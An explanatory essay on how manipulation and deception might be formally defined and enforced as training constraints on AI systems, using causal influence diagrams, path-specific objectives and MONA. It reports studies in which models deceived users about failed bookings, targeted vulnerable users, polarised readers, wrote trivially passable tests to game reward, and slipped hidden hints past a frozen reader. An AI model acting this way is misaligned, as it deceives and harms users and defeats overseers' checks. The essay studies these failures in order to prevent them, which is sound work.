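# Formal definitions of manipulation and deception as constraints on AI systems

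## What must a definition of manipulation or deception do to serve as a rule for an AI system?

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that gets a person to do or believe something other than through their own informed judgement. Deception does this by giving the person false beliefs. Philosophers have argued about the exact boundaries of both for decades, and the question now matters in practice to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They train many AI systems on how people respond, and such a system can get more favourable responses by manipulating or deceiving people. A developer who wants to forbid this needs a definition exact enough for a computer to evaluate, or at least for two testers to apply in the same way.

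The reward, the number that training is designed to maximize, can encourage manipulation or deception. A reward that counts clicks, approving ratings or sales counts them regardless of how the system obtained them. For example, a sales chatbot can sell more headphones either by finding out what a customer needs or by overstating the battery life.

Experiments show systems taking the second route. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the failure, so it learned to report that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-style chat, the researchers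 made only 2% of users prone to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. After training on social media engagement, one of them, Qwen, won about 57.5% of head-to-head contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts that an AI judge flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. These rates are low in absolute terms, and greater success did not always come with more dishonesty. The other model, Llama, also gained engagement, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 6.64% under one training method and to 5.53% under the other. Those are the only two of the twenty reported comparisons in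 which the harmful behaviour became rarer, and it grew even when El and Zou explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

So an instruction in a prompt is a weak safeguard. The developer wants a constraint, which is a rule that the system's behaviour must satisfy, enforced by a procedure that penalises or blocks violations. "Do not manipulate" cannot yet serve as a constraint, because a training process cannot count manipulation the way it counts clicks until someone specifies which quantity, in which data, the word refers to.

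### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

Suppose one partner wants the other to clean the house. Pointing out that it is the other's turn and that the kitchen has begun to smell is persuasion, because it offers reasons that the other can weigh and reject. Threatening to move out unless the house is clean by evening is coercion. The threat is open and the other partner can reason about it, but it leaves only one acceptable option.

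Someone might manipulate their partner into cleaning by casually mentioning how spotless a friend's flat is, knowing that the partner is touchy about this and will not notice the purpose of the remark. The remark may be entirely true. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a case of deception in which one partner lies that their mother is coming to visit, and the other sensibly decides to clean based on that false premise.

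Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, treat deception as a special case of it, since planting a false belief is one way to influence someone without their noticing. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) also classify deception as a kind of manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. If deception is only one kind of manipulation, a system can comply with a ban on deception and still manipulate someone, as with the remark about the friend's flat. A ban on false statements covers even less, because a true statement can mislead. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about real recent crashes.

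Researchers use "persuasion" in different senses. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some apply it to all influence, including force, while others reserve it for appeals to reason. They use it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, so a "persuasive" effect reported in a study that follows their usage may be either. The two can also occur together, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. A rule that has to label the whole session as one or the other will mislabel part of it.

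Developers also have no agreed definition to borrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and reports difficulties for all of them. Some philosophers doubt that a single definition exists.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition either. They describe four axes along which definitions differ:

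- Incentives: whether the system gets more reward in training if it changes a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Intent: whether the system's behaviour is best understood as the product of some planning about its effects, as opposed to an accident.
- Covertness: the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: whether the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

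Each axis requires different evidence. Incentives are a property of the training set-up, so investigators can in principle study them before the system exists. Evidence about intent comes from the system itself, above all from how its behaviour shifts when its circumstances change. To assess covertness, investigators have to find out what the person understood. Asking them is unreliable, because people can be mistaken about how a system works and the question itself may suggest the answer. Assessing harm requires a baseline, an account of how the person would have fared without the system, which is hard to choose. If the baseline were the person's initial state, for instance, every change would look like damage, including what a reader learns from the news.

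### How a definition becomes a rule

A developer can put a definition to work at several points, and what is observable differs from one to the next.

The most direct way to apply a definition as a rule is a penalty, which the developer subtracts from the reward during training whenever the system manipulates or deceives. Every training conversation needs a score, so scoring has to be automatic and use little compute. The score might come from another AI model that reads the transcript or, in a simulation that records both the truth and the listener's beliefs, from the distance between them. A penalty cannot account for what happens after the conversation ends, such as a user regretting a decision six months later.

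Another way is to change the training objective so that manipulation no longer earns reward. This removes the need to detect manipulation in the system's output, but the developer has to know the causal routes by which an action earns reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with a person standing on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent that maximises reward shoves the person into the river and takes the short path. The paper treats the person's position as a *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. It then trains the agent on an objective that leaves out whatever the agent gains by changing that state, so the agent takes the long way round. In a realistic case the delicate state would be something like a user's beliefs or mood, and someone would have to define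 what it includes.

A developer can also leave training unchanged and test the resulting *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its action from what it observes, rejecting it if it fails the definition. One version, shielding, requires a policy already known to be safe, which the developer keeps if the new one fails. The check requires predicting what the policy would do in situations that may never have come up, such as one in which the user already holds the belief the system aims to produce. That takes a simulator or a causal model.

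The last stage is the audit after training, which requires the system's outputs and, ideally, human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. It distinguishes *process harm*, the wrong done by trying to bypass someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows if the attempt works and the change is bad for the person. Before release, evaluators can reliably observe only the model's behaviour, and they cannot ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers to test whether the model can cause it. The researchers therefore counted manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm and measured shifts in participants' beliefs and choices as a proxy for outcome harm. The number of cues did not consistently predict how far people shifted,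 so an audit based only on transcripts can misjudge how much effect a model has.

Audits also tend to miss behavior they aren't designed to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which probably made the flattery worse. The company's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

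### Three tests for a definition

A definition that is to serve as a constraint has to pass three tests.

1. Can one compute it from what is available?
2. Does it spare legitimate influence?
3. Does it hold when a system is optimised against it?

Whether a definition can be computed depends on how the rule is enforced. A definition of intent that refers to the system's goals and its picture of the world may be clear, but a tester cannot simply read either of these from a language model. A definition that refers to the user's considered wishes has the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that monitoring for manipulation requires access to the model's outputs, which is an obstacle for anyone outside the company.

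A definition that serves as a rule must permit legitimate influence, which strict definitions tend to forbid. One cautious proposal is to treat all intentional influence on people as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, since its purpose is to change what students believe. Broad definitions based on non-rational influence would also include graphic warnings about smoking, which work on the emotions and may tell the viewer nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these warnings are not obviously manipulative. Cases like these, where legitimate influence falls under the definition, are *false alarms*. A *miss* is manipulation or deception that falls outside it. Widening a definition usually means fewer misses but more false alarms, and Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation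 are likely to curtail educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI that people benefit from.

The third test, which applies only to rules for systems that learn, is whether the definition still works when it is used in training. A definition may classify ordinary conversations almost perfectly and still fail here, because training reinforces whatever earns high reward, including harmful behavior that the definition misses. Williams and colleagues found this when they tried to fix their booking assistant by having a second model remove conversations with harmful behavior from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at the destination, and the screening model missed much of this. Bengio and colleagues describe the same danger in training models to be truthful, which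 can end up rewarding deception that is subtler and harder to detect.

How demanding this test is depends on how the rule is used. A training penalty is under full optimization pressure at every step. An audit is under much less if its results never feed back into training, but a developer who retrains a model until it passes has in effect made the audit part of the training.

### Causal models and the recommender example

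Many of the formal definitions use the same family of models, which a small example can illustrate. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that chooses what to show a viewer, an example adapted from earlier work by Evans and Kasirzadeh. The viewer prefers either comedy or drama, with probability 0.5 each, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The viewer watches if the content matches their preference or is addictive. The recommender aims to maximise watching, and scores 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if not.

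A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of this situation in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It has separate nodes for the system's decisions, for facts about the world and for the utility, which is whatever the system is trained to maximise. The recommender's diagram has four nodes:

- X, the viewer's preference (a fact about the world)
- D, the content shown (the decision)
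- H, whether the viewer watches (a fact about the world)
- U, the score (the utility)

Arrows run from X and D to H, because both affect whether the viewer watches, and from H to U. Another arrow runs from X to D. An arrow into a decision is called an *information link*, and this one means that the system observes X before it chooses.

The path from D through H to U already shows that the recommender can affect its score by affecting the viewer. This is the basic idea behind what *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an instrumental control incentive.

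The diagram does not say how strong any of these effects are. A *structural causal influence model* supplies that. As Everitt and colleagues define it, it consists of the diagram, a set of background variables (one for each node) that carry all the randomness, a function for every node except the decisions, and a probability distribution over the background variables that makes them independent of one another. In the example the functions are short:

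- X takes the value of its background variable, which is comedy with probability 0.5 and drama otherwise.
- H = watch if D = X or D = addictive, and H = not watch in all other cases.
- U = 1 if H = watch, and U = 0 otherwise.

D has no function, because that is what the system has to choose. A policy fills the gap by naming the content to show for each preference. Once it is in place, every probability in the model is fixed, and so is the expected score:

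E[U] = 0.5 × (score when the viewer prefers comedy) + 0.5 × (score when the viewer prefers drama)

With three kinds of content and two preferences, there are nine possible policies that involve no randomness. Five are enough to show the problem. The last column uses a modified version of the model, explained below.

| Policy | Shown to comedy viewers | Shown to drama viewers | Expected score | Expected score if the viewer is not tempted |
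|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | comedy | drama | 1 | 1 |
| Addictive | addictive | addictive | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | comedy | addictive | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixed, reversed | addictive | drama | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy | comedy | comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ward and colleagues contrast the helpful policy with the addictive one. Both get the maximum score of 1, as do the two mixed policies. Training on the score alone does not favor any of the four, so which one it produces will depend on accidents such as what the system tried first. More data would not help, since the four scores are exactly equal. The mixed policies correspond, in this toy example, to the therapy chatbot, which treated most users well and exploited the rest.

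To tell the policies apart, we need to ask what would happen if something were different. We can ask this formally with an *intervention*, which replaces the functions that determine one or more variables in the model. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value. For example, setting X to drama makes the helpful policy show drama, while the addictive policy shows the same content as before. A soft intervention gives the variable a new function, so its value can still vary.

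Ward and colleagues represent a viewer who is not tempted by addictive content with a soft intervention on H, which sets H = watch if and only if D = X. Under this change, the helpful policy's expected score is still 1, while the addictive policy's drops to 0 (last column of the table). If the recommender could choose its policy again for such a viewer, only the helpful one would be optimal.

Formal definitions of intent also use interventions, but these guarantee an outcome in advance to test whether the system would still act as it does. Modeling deception usually requires a *structural causal game*, a larger model in which several agents have their own decisions and utilities.

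The calculation is this clean because the model already contains a category called "addictive" and a function for the viewer who resists it. A video platform has neither, so it would have to use experiments as well as its viewing logs to estimate how people would have behaved without some pull on their attention. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear even which nodes the diagram for a real system should contain, since a person's beliefs and preferences are not neatly separated. The soft intervention also requires a judgement that data cannot settle. Someone has to decide whether the cliffhanger at the end of an episode belongs to the viewer's taste for drama and the automatic start of the next episode is temptation, or the other way round, and that decision affects which policy counts as helpful.

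## Is a system manipulative because it gains from changing people?

The recommender can get a perfect score by serving its viewers or by tempting them. In both cases, it gains by affecting what they do, and under definitions based on incentives, that gain is the criterion for manipulation.

### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues give this idea an exact form. Take a structural causal influence model with one decision, and pick a variable V that the system might influence. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on V if, for some alternative decision d and some observation o,

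E[U_V(d) | o] ≠ E[U | o] under every optimal policy.

Here U is the score, and V(d) is the value V would have taken if the system had chosen d. U_V(d) is the score that results when V takes that value while everything else follows from the system's actual decision. If the system could choose its influence on V separately from all its other effects, and that choice would change the expected score, then controlling V is a means to the score.

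The recommender has such an incentive on H, the variable for whether the viewer watches. If a viewer prefers comedy, every optimal policy shows either comedy or addictive content, the viewer watches, and the score is 1. If H instead took the value it would have had after a drama, the viewer would not watch and the score would be 0. The recommender has no such incentive on X, the viewer's preference, because nothing it shows can change X in this model.

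The result is the same for the helpful policy and the addictive one, because the diagram does not fix the policy at D and its arrows do not depend on which policy is used. An incentive in this sense is a property of the training set-up, so it cannot distinguish between two policies that the set-up rewards equally.

A developer can get a first answer from the diagram without calculating anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on V exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through V to the utility. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities for it produces that incentive. Without the path, no choice does, because either the decision cannot affect V or V cannot affect the utility.

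A diagram can admit an incentive that the system does not have. Suppose we represent craving for addictive content with its own node, C. C is "yes" if D = addictive, and the viewer watches if D = X or C = yes. The scores do not change. There is now a path from D through C and H to U, so the diagram admits an incentive on craving. But the recommender has no such incentive by the exact definition, which requires that changing C make a difference under every optimal policy. Under the helpful policy it makes none, because the viewer watches with or without a craving. A developer who relied on the exact definition would approve this set-up, although training could just as well produce the addictive policy.

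Without the arrow from X to D, the recommender can no longer base its choice on what each viewer prefers. Showing everyone comedy, or everyone drama, scores 0.5 on average. Showing everyone addictive content scores 1 and is the only optimal policy, but it would score 0 without the craving. Losing information about its viewers has therefore given the recommender the incentive in the exact sense. The graphical test flags craving in both cases. It is the more cautious of the two tests, and often the only practical one, since developers seldom know the functions.

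Side effects don't count under either test. If every optimal policy for a news app made readers anxious, but their anxiety didn't affect its score, the app would have no instrumental control incentive on anxiety.

### Recommenders that change their users

In the one-shot example, the viewer's preference is fixed. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines preferences that can change. It models a news recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to more reward over time.

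The diagram for such a recommender needs a node for interests that the user's clicks do not reveal, in addition to what the system records: recent clicks, the recommendation, the clicks that follow, and the reward computed from them. Kasirzadeh and Evans show why with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends are in the photographs. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about federal politics, even though their records are identical. The diagram also needs an arrow from earlier recommendations to the user's interests, since what people read can change what interests them. This creates a path from the recommendation through the user's interests to later clicks and reward.

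In their terms, user tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing those interests. A trained recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not change interests.

They then simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. The simulation included one effect, loosely based on research into social media, in which articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

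In roughly the first quarter of a session, the trained recommender inferred the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. This made them more partisan, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because it could not usefully polarise them.

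For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards and polarised users only by accident. Even so, training consistently converged on the tampering policy. The learning algorithm found and used the polarising effect without any direct record of users' opinions. The researchers built that effect into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how strong it is on a real platform.

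### Incentives that a change of algorithm can reveal

A recommender can also improve its results by changing who its users are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system scored in training on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They distinguish three properties of incentives that are often conflated. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

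A small test of when an incentive is revealed has a system play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more immediately, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next round. Cooperation stands for giving up some reward now to make later reward easier to get, for example by reshaping an audience. The system is set to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect every time.

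With ordinary training it nearly always did. But many systems learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward was the same, but this process selected learners that had done well, and those tended to be the ones that had cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in three of five runs even without population-based training. It tended to repeat its moves, so it attributed the benefit of the previous act of cooperation to the current one.

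The same happened in a toy news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, and users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, which suggests that only fairly competent learners respond to the incentive. The researchers' remedy was to rotate learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not well in the recommender.

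A system's reward function may not show all of its incentives. If a company trains a recommender on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version brings in the most revenue over a quarter, it adds an outer loop of selection, which could favor versions that change users in profitable ways. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises this possibility for recommenders that companies repeatedly retrain and tune.

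### Why longer horizons strengthen the incentive

The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts towards an action's value during training. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses its effect using the example of Bob, a user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first piece of conspiracy content, so it earns a reward of −100, but it changes him, and he values each later piece at +100. The total reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is always to convert him.

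They prove a general version for a simple class of models in which a particular action lets the system permanently change a person. If the changed person yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged one ever could, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to make the change. Any reward the system loses by making the change is lost only once, while the benefit continues at every later step. Longer horizons also make more kinds of influence possible during training, since a system that optimises over a single step cannot learn a ten-step plan.

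Shortening the horizon does not remove every such incentive, and it can create one. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. A recommender with a one-step horizon will therefore recommend it, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn that the lost trust outweighs the click. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

These results use a broader definition of incentive than Everitt's. For Carroll, Foote and colleagues, an incentive exists if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would under a policy that does nothing. This includes side effects, as with the anxious newsreaders, as well as changes the system gains from.

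### The tutor

On the strict view, all such incentivised influence is manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute a version of this view to both Krueger's group and Evans and Kasirzadeh. One advantage is that nobody has to decide which changes in people's opinions are good. Few people would want a technology company to decide that for political views.

Krueger and colleagues are themselves more permissive than this. They write that shifts caused by an algorithm are often desirable, such as when a collision warning changes how people drive. They also don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

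The strict position would apply to tutoring chatbots, as it does to the program that orders maths exercises. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a small language model trained on two scores. One rewards replies after which a simulated student is likely to answer correctly, and the other, from another AI model, rewards sound teaching practice. The first score depends on how the tutor's reply affects what the student believes, and therefore how the student answers. This gives the tutor an instrumental control incentive on the student's beliefs, and without that incentive it would have no reason to teach.

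The incentive also can't be used to tell good tutoring from bad. A tutor can explain a method or give away the answer, and either can produce a correct reply. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that a reward for learning gains favours teaching over telling only when learning is measured in certain ways. Two tutors can therefore teach quite differently even if both have the same path from reply to belief to reward, just as the helpful and addictive recommenders have the same diagram.

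A finer mathematical description may not be enough to distinguish the tutor from the recommender that converts Bob. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think the formal structure is sometimes insufficient, because the same model of Bob can be paired with a different story in which the influence looks desirable. They propose permitting influence only if the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, under every set of values they might come to hold. A maths course could plausibly pass this test. But applying it requires knowing all those possible values, and where they conflict strongly, as in Bob's case, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

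### What an incentive test misses

Language models first learn by predicting human text, which includes novels, advertising and arguments in which people manipulate each other. A model can pick up manipulative techniques from this text even though this stage of training does not reward it for their effect on a reader. A diagram of the prediction task has no path from the model's output through a person's beliefs to the score, so under this test the model has no incentive to manipulate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues conclude that an analysis of incentives has to cover the whole training set-up, including the data. Even then, the definition would be incomplete, because a system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

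The test fails in a different way when the diagram lacks the right variable. The recommender diagram that contains only clicks has no node for the user's opinions, so no path can run through them, and a recommender that polarises its users passes the test. Even unlimited data about the variables already in the diagram might not reveal the omission, as with Alice and Bob, whose records were identical.

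It is hard to choose variables to represent a person's mental state. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain that methods for learning what people want from their choices or ratings usually pick up a mixture of preferences, beliefs, moods and passing temptations. If a developer uses a single variable for all of these, teaching someone a fact and making them angry both count as influencing that variable. Separate variables would distinguish the two, but the boundary between them is unclear, and the system may not represent the world in these categories. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that a system's plans might influence someone's mind without looking like plans to do so.

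### From incentive to behaviour

A system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data, trained too briefly or settled on another good policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for tampering. Ward and colleagues show that intent has the same graphical criteria as the instrumental control incentive, so the diagram alone cannot establish intent either.

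Recent work on language models finds both outcomes. Williams and colleagues found that models reliably acted on the incentive when rewarded with simulated users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a set of production chat models whose developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model rewarded for these ratings could learn to flatter. The developers still used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

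*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures how strongly a reward favours a behaviour, which a diagram cannot do. The researchers looked at replies that could disempower users, for example by directly answering a value judgement that the user had handed over, when the model could have asked about the user's own values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a preference model, an AI model that supplies the reward in training, scored highest. Choosing from more replies makes the optimisation stronger. With a standard preference model, stronger optimisation neither substantially raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies, although raw user feedback would have suggested a strong preference for them. However, the method only selects among replies the model already produces, whereas full training could reach new ones.

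Incentives can also arise when a model is in use. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent (2026)* tested frontier models on six tasks. In an inbox-sorting task, simply stating an incentive in the prompt had little effect, as the researchers had predicted. In bargaining and committee tasks, where the incentive was part of how the task worked, it changed the models' behaviour. These incentives arise within a task rather than from rewards in training, but they give testers a similar reason for caution, because a stated incentive is a poor predictor of what a model will do.

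### What a developer can check before training

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) knew of no work that applied causal influence diagrams to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues have since done so in *MONA* (2025). They compare ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts all later rewards, with a method that rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. Using a diagram of each method, they prove that ordinary training gives a model control incentives over the states and rewards of the current step and all later ones, whereas their method limits these incentives to the current step.

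For a chat model, this method would remove the incentive to influence the user over several turns to get a favourable rating at the end. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. They add that the method cannot prevent sycophancy that is rewarded within a single reply, and that a model may pursue a plan its training never encouraged.

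A diagram supports this kind of conclusion well because developers know many of its arrows before training begins. They decide what the reward depends on and over how many steps. If the diagram is right and has no path to the reward through a user's beliefs, the system has no instrumental control incentive on those beliefs, however capable it becomes. The system cannot learn to evade this result, as it might learn to evade a classifier that screens transcripts. Methods such as path-specific objectives use the result to design training that doesn't create the unwanted incentive.

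If there is a path, a developer learns much less, because the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether the influence would be good for the person. The incentive's strength can also change while the diagram stays the same. A weak system may gain nothing from trying to change people because doing so takes too much effort, while a more persuasive successor trained on the same reward may gain a lot.

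The analysis also depends on whether the diagram includes every arrow, and an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how easily one can be left out. A model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. In one version, the researchers rewarded each summary according to the decision that a separate, frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The reward covered only a single step, so the model should have gained nothing by planning further ahead. But the reward now depended on the frozen copy's decision, and the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. A diagram that omitted this dependence would have shown no incentive to influence the reader.

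## Can training remove the gain from influencing people?

If a system's decision can affect its reward through a person's beliefs, a developer can train the system on a path-specific objective, which excludes whatever the system gains along that causal path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

### Delicate and robust state

The developer first divides everything the system can affect into a delicate state, Z, and a robust state, S. For a news app, Z might be a reader's political views and S the bandwidth the app uses.

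Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give several reasons why a reward for a delicate state can be hard to write. People may think a company shouldn't rank the possible values at all, as with political views. The designers may have a ranking but not trust themselves to write it down. The law may forbid rewarding the state, as when a trading system could profit by moving a market price. Or the state may be the machinery that computes the reward, and a system could alter that machinery to remove any penalty for doing so.

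Leaving Z out of the reward function is not enough, since a recommender can polarise its users to earn clicks.

### Scoring an action as if it had not changed the person

Once the developer has divided the world, training works as follows:

1. Choose a default action, ā, such as showing a random article, and assume a policy π for the system's later decisions.
2. Work out what the delicate state would have been if the system had chosen ā. Call this Z(ā).
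3. For each action a that the system might take, compute the score with everything else responding to a as usual, but with the delicate state held at Z(ā).
4. Train the system to choose the action with the highest score.

Ordinary training and path-specific training differ in one symbol:

Ordinary objective: E[U_{π, a, Z(a)}]

Path-specific objective: E[U_{π, a, Z(ā)}]

The full definition also subtracts the score of the default action. That score is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it does not change which one scores best.

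Farquhar, Carey and Everitt prove that this objective leaves the agent with no instrumental control incentive on Z. Holding the delicate state at Z(ā) amounts to deleting every arrow through which the decision could reach it. An agent that is optimal under the new objective maximises reward in the remaining diagram, which has no path from the decision through Z to the utility. The proof requires that Z(ā) not depend on anything the agent's actual action affects, since any such dependence would restore the incentive.

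In the recommender example with a separate node for craving, suppose craving is the delicate state and the default is to show comedy, which causes no craving. The changed objective then scores every policy as if the viewer had no craving. This breaks the four-way tie, and only the helpful policy remains optimal.

The result depends on which default the developer chooses and what the developer declares delicate. If the default were to show addictive content, the objective would be calculated as if there were a craving in every case, and all nine policies would score 1. If the developer instead declared watching itself delicate, every policy would get the same score as the default, and the recommender would have nothing to learn.

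A developer can estimate Z(ā) in three ways. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy. A developer who cannot simulate the whole system can use a rule for how the state usually develops. The crudest method is to freeze the state at its current value, which works if the state would have changed little.

### The person on the path

In the riverside example from the opening section, the agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Its exact payoffs are as follows.

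| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. For the path-specific agent, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt freeze the person's position at its current value, so the objective evaluates the next move as if the person were still standing on the path. Barging therefore gains this agent nothing, and it takes the long path, which is worth 1.

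They also scored both agents by an "oracle" measure, which represents what the designers really want and subtracts 11 for barging. Neither agent trains on it. The ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. A simple penalty for barging would have worked equally well in this example, as they acknowledge. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

When the researchers made the path-specific agent choose at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident. It then took the short path, since the person was already in the river. Its average reward rose to 1.43 and its oracle score fell to 0.9. They consider this flexibility usually desirable, but it is more worrying when the delicate state is someone's mind. A recommender that accidentally left a user with a craving would treat the craving as given at its next decision and gain from serving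 it.

A developer who judges systems by reward will think the path-specific agent is worse, since it earns 1 where the ordinary agent earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern with MONA, the method that rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did much better on held-out, high-quality tests. Lower reward can also reflect a real loss, because a system trained this way will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. The researchers do not recommend the method for today's systems.

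### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in the toy news recommender in which population-based training had made users' interests drift faster. Their version had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal, meaning they visited more often, and users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Training lasted 2,000 steps, with a round of copying and replacement every ten steps. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

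They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The recommenders still learned from clicks, but the researchers now calculated the score that decided which recommenders to copy as if preferences had not responded to the recommendations. They tried all three ways of estimating the delicate state. One froze preferences at their initial values, another assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the third simulated a recommender that chose articles at random.

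All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and the simulated random recommender slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was about the same as without the intervention, loyalty changed just as fast, and training took less than 15% longer. None of the three stopped the drift, and even a recommender that never learned and chose entirely at random caused some.

The experiment also helps explain why rotating learners between copies of the environment had worked poorly in this recommender. Rotation slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. The learners also returned to the same copies at regular intervals, so rotation weakened the incentive without removing it.

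### Not trying to influence, and not influencing

An agent trained on a path-specific objective does not try to influence the delicate state, but it may still influence it, even systematically, while pursuing something else. In the experiment, an accurate recommender repeatedly showed users the same topics, and that alone narrowed their interests.

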